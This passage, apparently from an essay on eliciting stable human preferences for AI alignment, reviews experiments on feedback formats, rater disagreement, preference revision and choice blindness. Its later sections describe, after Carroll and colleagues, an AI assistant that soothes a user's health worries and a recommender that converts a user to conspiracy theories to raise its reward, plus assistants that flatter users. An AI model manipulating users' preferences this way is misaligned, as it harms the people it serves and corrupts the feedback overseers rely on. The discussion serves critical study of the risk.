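Most disagreements between the two formats involve ties, and only one comparison in seven is an outright reversal. Ties were common partly because Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's scores and rounded the result to a whole number. How much guidance these data give depends on what a tie means. If a tie means that people would accept either answer, it conflicts with a strict preference in the other format, and only 27% of pairs have a ranking that both formats support. If it means only that the scale was too coarse to show a difference, the other format's preference can be used, and the figure rises to 72%.

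These percentages can't measure how much of any one person's values stays the same across formats, because different people used each format. Even within a single format, people often disagreed. When four people ranked the same pairs, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

The feedback format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared answers side by side, they preferred the small model's answers to those of a reference system 34% of the time without a reward model, 39% with the one trained on ratings, and 45% with the one trained on rankings. When people scored the answers instead, the ratings-trained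 model did slightly better, with a gain of 5.0 points over using no reward model, compared with 4.3 for the rankings-trained one. A developer who accepted only what both formats supported could conclude that either reward model was better than none, but not which one to use.

Relying only on unanimous data can also weaken what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and the raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling the disagreement, and another AI model scored the results.

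| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by only a sixth as much as training on all ratings. Some of this difference probably comes from the amount of data, since requiring agreement discards most responses. But the amount of data can't explain all the results in the table. Averaging worked much better than random selection, even though both leave one rating per response. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety.

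Their result concerns agreement between people, so it is evidence against training only on ratings that people agree on. It doesn't show that developers should keep ratings from a person who contradicts themselves. Lower toxicity is also only one sign of a well-aligned model, and another measure might favour a different way of combining the ratings.

The rating scale made a smaller difference. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. However, people answered only on the five-point scale. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that their answers were converted to the shorter scales and that this may not preserve their meaning. The comparison therefore shows how discarding detail from the ratings affects a model, but not how people would have answered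 on a shorter scale.

### From shared values to particular choices

A defender of the stable core could reply that these studies measure the wrong judgments. People may waver over particular patients or chatbot answers while holding steady views about what matters in general, and an AI system could apply those general views itself. This would work if the general views were enough to settle particular cases.

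Suppose everyone agrees which direction is better for each of the eight facts in the kidney study, such as more years of life and fewer crimes. That agreement settles a case only when one patient is at least as good as the other on every fact. If either patient were equally likely to be better on each fact, this would happen in 2 out of 256 cases, or less than 1%. The true share would be somewhat higher because facts about patients are related. For example, obesity can affect the chance of rejection.

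Agreement on the order of importance helps far more. Suppose each fact favours one patient or the other by the same amount before weighting. We can go down the list from the most important fact to the least, giving a point to whichever patient each fact favours. If one patient never falls behind, that patient wins under any weights that respect the order. With eight such facts, this settles about 55% of cases. A stable order of values would therefore be useful if people had one.

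The order of a person's values isn't enough, however, when the differences between options vary in size, as most real ones do. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One would gain 15 years of life and has no children, and the other would gain 10 years and has two children. Two people say that years of life matter most. The first counts each child as two extra years, so the score is 15 to 14 and the patient without children gets the kidney. The second counts each child as three years, so the score is 15 to 16 and the parent gets it. To predict either choice, an AI system needs the number of years that person thinks a child is worth. Amounts like this are the easiest for anchors and changes of method to shift.

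People do seem to differ in this way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 members of the public explained their kidney decisions in interviews. They gave different weights to the same facts, and half used cut-offs or otherwise gave some differences more weight than others. For example, someone who cares only whether a patient has any children would treat one child and four children alike. Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview, and six said they were unsure of some decisions. The sample is too small to estimate how common each approach is, but it shows that similar concerns can lead to different rules.

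Inventories agree most on comparisons between opposing values, such as achievement and benevolence, but the choice between these two patients depends on a different comparison. Both patients' claims to the kidney appeal to concern for other people's welfare, so the choice falls almost entirely within benevolence and universalism, neighbouring values on which inventories agree less well. An AI system guided by a stable preference for kindness over power would not sell the kidney to the highest bidder, but it could not use that preference to decide which patient to save.

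## Which answer people keep after seeing that their answers conflict

A core built only from consistent answers leaves out both sides of a conflict, even when one is better. Suppose someone gives the kidney to one patient on Monday, then gives it to the other on Thursday after noticing something they had missed. Thursday's answer is better, but P* leaves the patients unranked. Researchers have looked for such cases by showing people their own conflicting answers and asking which they stand by.

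### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, a statistician with his own theory of rational choice, to choose between gambles like these. A draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
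| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences conflict with the independence axiom, a rule in his own theory that people should ignore whatever two options share. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, and without them the two pairs are identical. Savage decided that choosing Gamble 4 had been an error and switched to Gamble 3.

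Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend this kind of reasoning against the philosopher John Broome, who criticises arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality. Even so, Savage could tell from the axiom only that his two answers conflicted. He would have satisfied it equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people choices that tested the axiom, then showed them an argument against what they had chosen. People who had broken the axiom read Savage's case for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Few of those who had broken it changed their choices. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that later experiments with modern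 methods confirmed the result.

### Reconsidering retirement investments

When an experimenter argues with people about their choices, they face some pressure to agree. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to avoid this by showing people only their own choices. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. For example, a student might see a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% chance, and later see the same prospect as a single 25% chance.

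When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could keep both choices, change either one, or change both. The researchers also asked about some pairs that already matched, to find out how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 repeated the procedure.

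These 237 students revised 46.0% of their conflicting choices to make them match, but abandoned only 1.9% of their matching choices. The table shows how often their choices conflicted at the start of the first session and at the end of the second.

| Type of conflict | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between presentations | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-step gamble against the equivalent single gamble | 26.1% | 8.9% |
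| Later investment chosen with or without first turning down a safe one | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Circular choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The second row is the easiest to interpret, because a student who treats the two gambles differently has probably miscalculated. The third row is an exception to the general decline. People may care about having turned down a safe investment, since they can compare any later loss with what they gave up. Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory of this kind and found no support for it, because the students' choices became more cautious about as often as bolder.

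The researchers asked students who had revised their choices why they had done so. In about 46% of responses, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". The researchers count both as signs that people had come to understand their preferences better. The first answer supports that reading, but we would also expect the second if the questions had created a new preference.

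Comparing the two sessions helps decide between these explanations. If students were discovering what they wanted, their final choices should match between sessions much better than their initial choices did. The match was 68.1% for initial choices and 72.2% for final ones, so disagreement between sessions fell by about an eighth, while conflicts between presentations fell by nearly two-thirds. Most returning students saw different sums of money the second time, which could hide some agreement. But among those who saw the same sums, the match rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%, a drop in disagreement of about a fifth.

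The students therefore seem to have learned something about what they wanted, but much more about how to make their answers consistent. Similarly, Ariely and colleagues found that an arbitrary first price led to later prices that were consistent with each other.

### Rules people say they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices to obey six standard rules of rational choice. For each rule, participants either let the researchers apply it on their behalf or made the choice themselves, with real money at stake. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85% accepted each standard rule, and only about 10% accepted each opposite.

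Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When a participant's choice broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed the choice and the rule on one screen. The participant could then change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict unresolved.

| Rule | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
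|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| The favourite of three options should also win with only two | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that two lotteries share shouldn't matter | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one shouldn't matter (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
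| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The remaining participants made some other change, which usually left a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They suspect that people left some conflicts alone because they were tired. In a version where participants paid $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

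The results for independence are much weaker. In an online follow-up with 500 people, those who had accepted the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to fit that equally often. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. The researchers treat this difference as only suggestive, but it fits poorly with the view that careful reflection leads people to the axiom.

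Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and gave less weight to people who had broken many rules. They found that people corrected their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about the favourite of three options. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people for the rule about the favourite of three options. Participants who had broken this rule after accepting it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

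The effect is real, but most violations remained. In the same experiment, 78% of participants accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. For those people, neither rule can have been a considered standard for judging their choices.

### When breaking a rule is deliberate

Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment to make the reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. They dropped the opposite rules, which could have made the standard ones look more attractive by comparison, and let all 237 participants review their choices whether or not these conflicted with a rule. They also used lotteries like these:

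| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 gives 38%, so Lottery 1 is better by the dominance rule. But someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting that outcome has a reason to break the rule.

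The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person accepted the rule in the end and corrected every choice that broke it. They called it deliberate if the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were deliberate and 30% were mistakes. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, one of the two rules that did well in Bayle and colleagues' reanalysis. For dominance, the two kinds were about equally common.

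The result differs from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because the studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. But the studies also used different lotteries and pointed out the conflict in different ways, and either difference could have affected what people decided. If so, asking people to reconsider is another elicitation method, and its results depend partly on how it is done.

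These experiments are also about gambling, where a formal rule can show that two answers conflict. Conflicts between values are often less clear, because someone who puts helping first on a rating scale and independence first in a choice may be thinking of different situations. The experiments are better evidence about whether people can recognise an inconsistency than about which values they will keep.

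### Defending answers nobody gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found that people can explain answers they never gave, so someone's explanation for keeping one of two conflicting answers may be weaker evidence than it seems that the answer is theirs. The researchers asked 160 volunteers how far they agreed with moral statements, some about general principles and some about current controversies. While the volunteers turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper came away from two of the statements and left wording with the opposite meaning beside the original ratings.

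The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain their ratings, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view. About half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness."

The volunteers may have had real opinions and trusted the form more than their memory. Even then, their fluent reasons were not evidence that they had held the view before. This is a problem for Liscio and colleagues' approach of trusting a person's explanation over their choice. It is also a risk for AI assistants, because a user who is wrongly told that she prefers gentle feedback may agree and give a sincere reason.

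Expertise doesn't necessarily make people's answers more consistent. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on trolley problems and on a choice between two responses to a deadly disease. The philosophers' judgments changed with the order of the trolley cases and with whether the disease outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. Both effects were at least as large among philosophers as among academics in other fields.

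The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

Imagining another wording is probably less effective than seeing two of one's own answers side by side, as Benjamin and colleagues' students did. The philosophers may never have realised that they would have answered differently under another wording. But their results are evidence against the simple advice to trust whatever people say after thinking it over, because the wording still influenced their answers despite their training and time to think.

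### Learning, noise and the time of year

Over longer periods, people change their answers even when no one points out a conflict. Participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues changed some of their kidney decisions from one session to the next. The researchers want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in moral reasoning and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention, but they warn that choices alone don't reliably show why someone changed.

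The order of the answers can help. Suppose two people each answer the same question ten times and choose A five times and B five times. The first person chooses A five times in a row and then B five times in a row, and the second goes back and forth. Any measure that only counts answers will call them equally unstable. But someone who flipped a coin each time would switch 4.5 times on average, and the chance that they would switch at most once is:

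(1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 10/512, or about 2%

The first person has therefore almost certainly changed in some lasting way, so an AI system that averaged their answers would follow a view they no longer hold.

A lasting or regular change in values need not be an improvement. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Schaller, 2026) analysed answers that 31,981 people in the United States gave to Schwartz's value survey over more than 13 years. The importance people gave to conformity, power, achievement and benevolence rose and fell twice a year, and different values peaked at different times. The pattern for conformity resembled an earlier finding about authority, loyalty and purity. The other three patterns came from exploratory analyses, and their explanations are speculative.

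These cycles appear in group averages, so they don't show that any particular person's values change with the time of year. If some people's do, the changes would not be random noise, because they recur every year. They would not look like learning either, because benevolence would become more important to the person twice a year and then less important again. Researchers who repeated the survey exactly twelve months later could miss the cycle and conclude that the person's values had stayed the same.

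### When an AI system changes the answer

A person's answers can also become stable because someone has worked to make them so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

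At that point Alice's ratings, rankings and choices might all favor fast food, and she might say on reflection that she is happy with the change. Her new preference could pass every test of stability, even though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues show how ordinary training can reward this. Let θ_t be the person's state of mind at time t, including their preferences, and let R_θ(a) be how good action a seems to someone in state θ. If the system scores each action by what the person thinks at the time, it maximises:

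U = Σ_t R_θt(a_t)

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after T exposures is −100 + 100(T − 1), which is positive from the third exposure onwards. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

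Using only Bob's original preferences, θ₀, would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them when training began, the system would keep showing them to him and make it harder for him to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could not act in many situations.

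Lock-in is a particular danger for an AI system restricted to the stable core. The system would act on a user's consistent answers, and its actions would shape what the user sees and gets used to, which would probably make the user's later answers even more consistent. The developer might then take the growing consistency as proof that the system had found the user's real values.

### When a new answer is a correction

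The clearest corrections are of factual mistakes. A patient who mistook death rates for survival rates, or a student who thought that two 50% chances in a row were better than a 25% chance, has a reason to change their answer no matter who pointed out the mistake. The revised answer is better, even though someone who never noticed the mistake would have looked more stable.

Without such a fact, a new answer can reasonably be treated as a correction if the person gives it again when someone points out the conflict in a different way, and again some weeks later when nobody mentions it. Suppose the assistant shows the novelist her request for blunt feedback and then her high ratings of gentle comments, and she says she wants blunt feedback. The assistant could ask again another day, showing her the ratings first. If she picks whichever comes first, she hasn't settled on a preference, however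 good her reasons sound. If she chooses blunt feedback both times, the assistant has a reason to follow that answer.

The assistant's developer shouldn't be the only judge of this, particularly if it earns more when users enjoy their conversations. An outside researcher could compare the novelist's answers with those of similar users whose assistants didn't flatter them. If only the users of flattering assistants came to prefer gentleness, the change would look more like Alice's.

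Some people keep both answers after seeing that they conflict. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, when students left a conflict in place, they most often said that the situations differed enough to justify different choices. An assistant should respect that reason when it can identify the difference, as it might with early and late drafts.

When someone corrects an answer, the old one should no longer count. An assistant that relies on P* will keep treating the novelist as undecided unless the developer removes the choices she has withdrawn.
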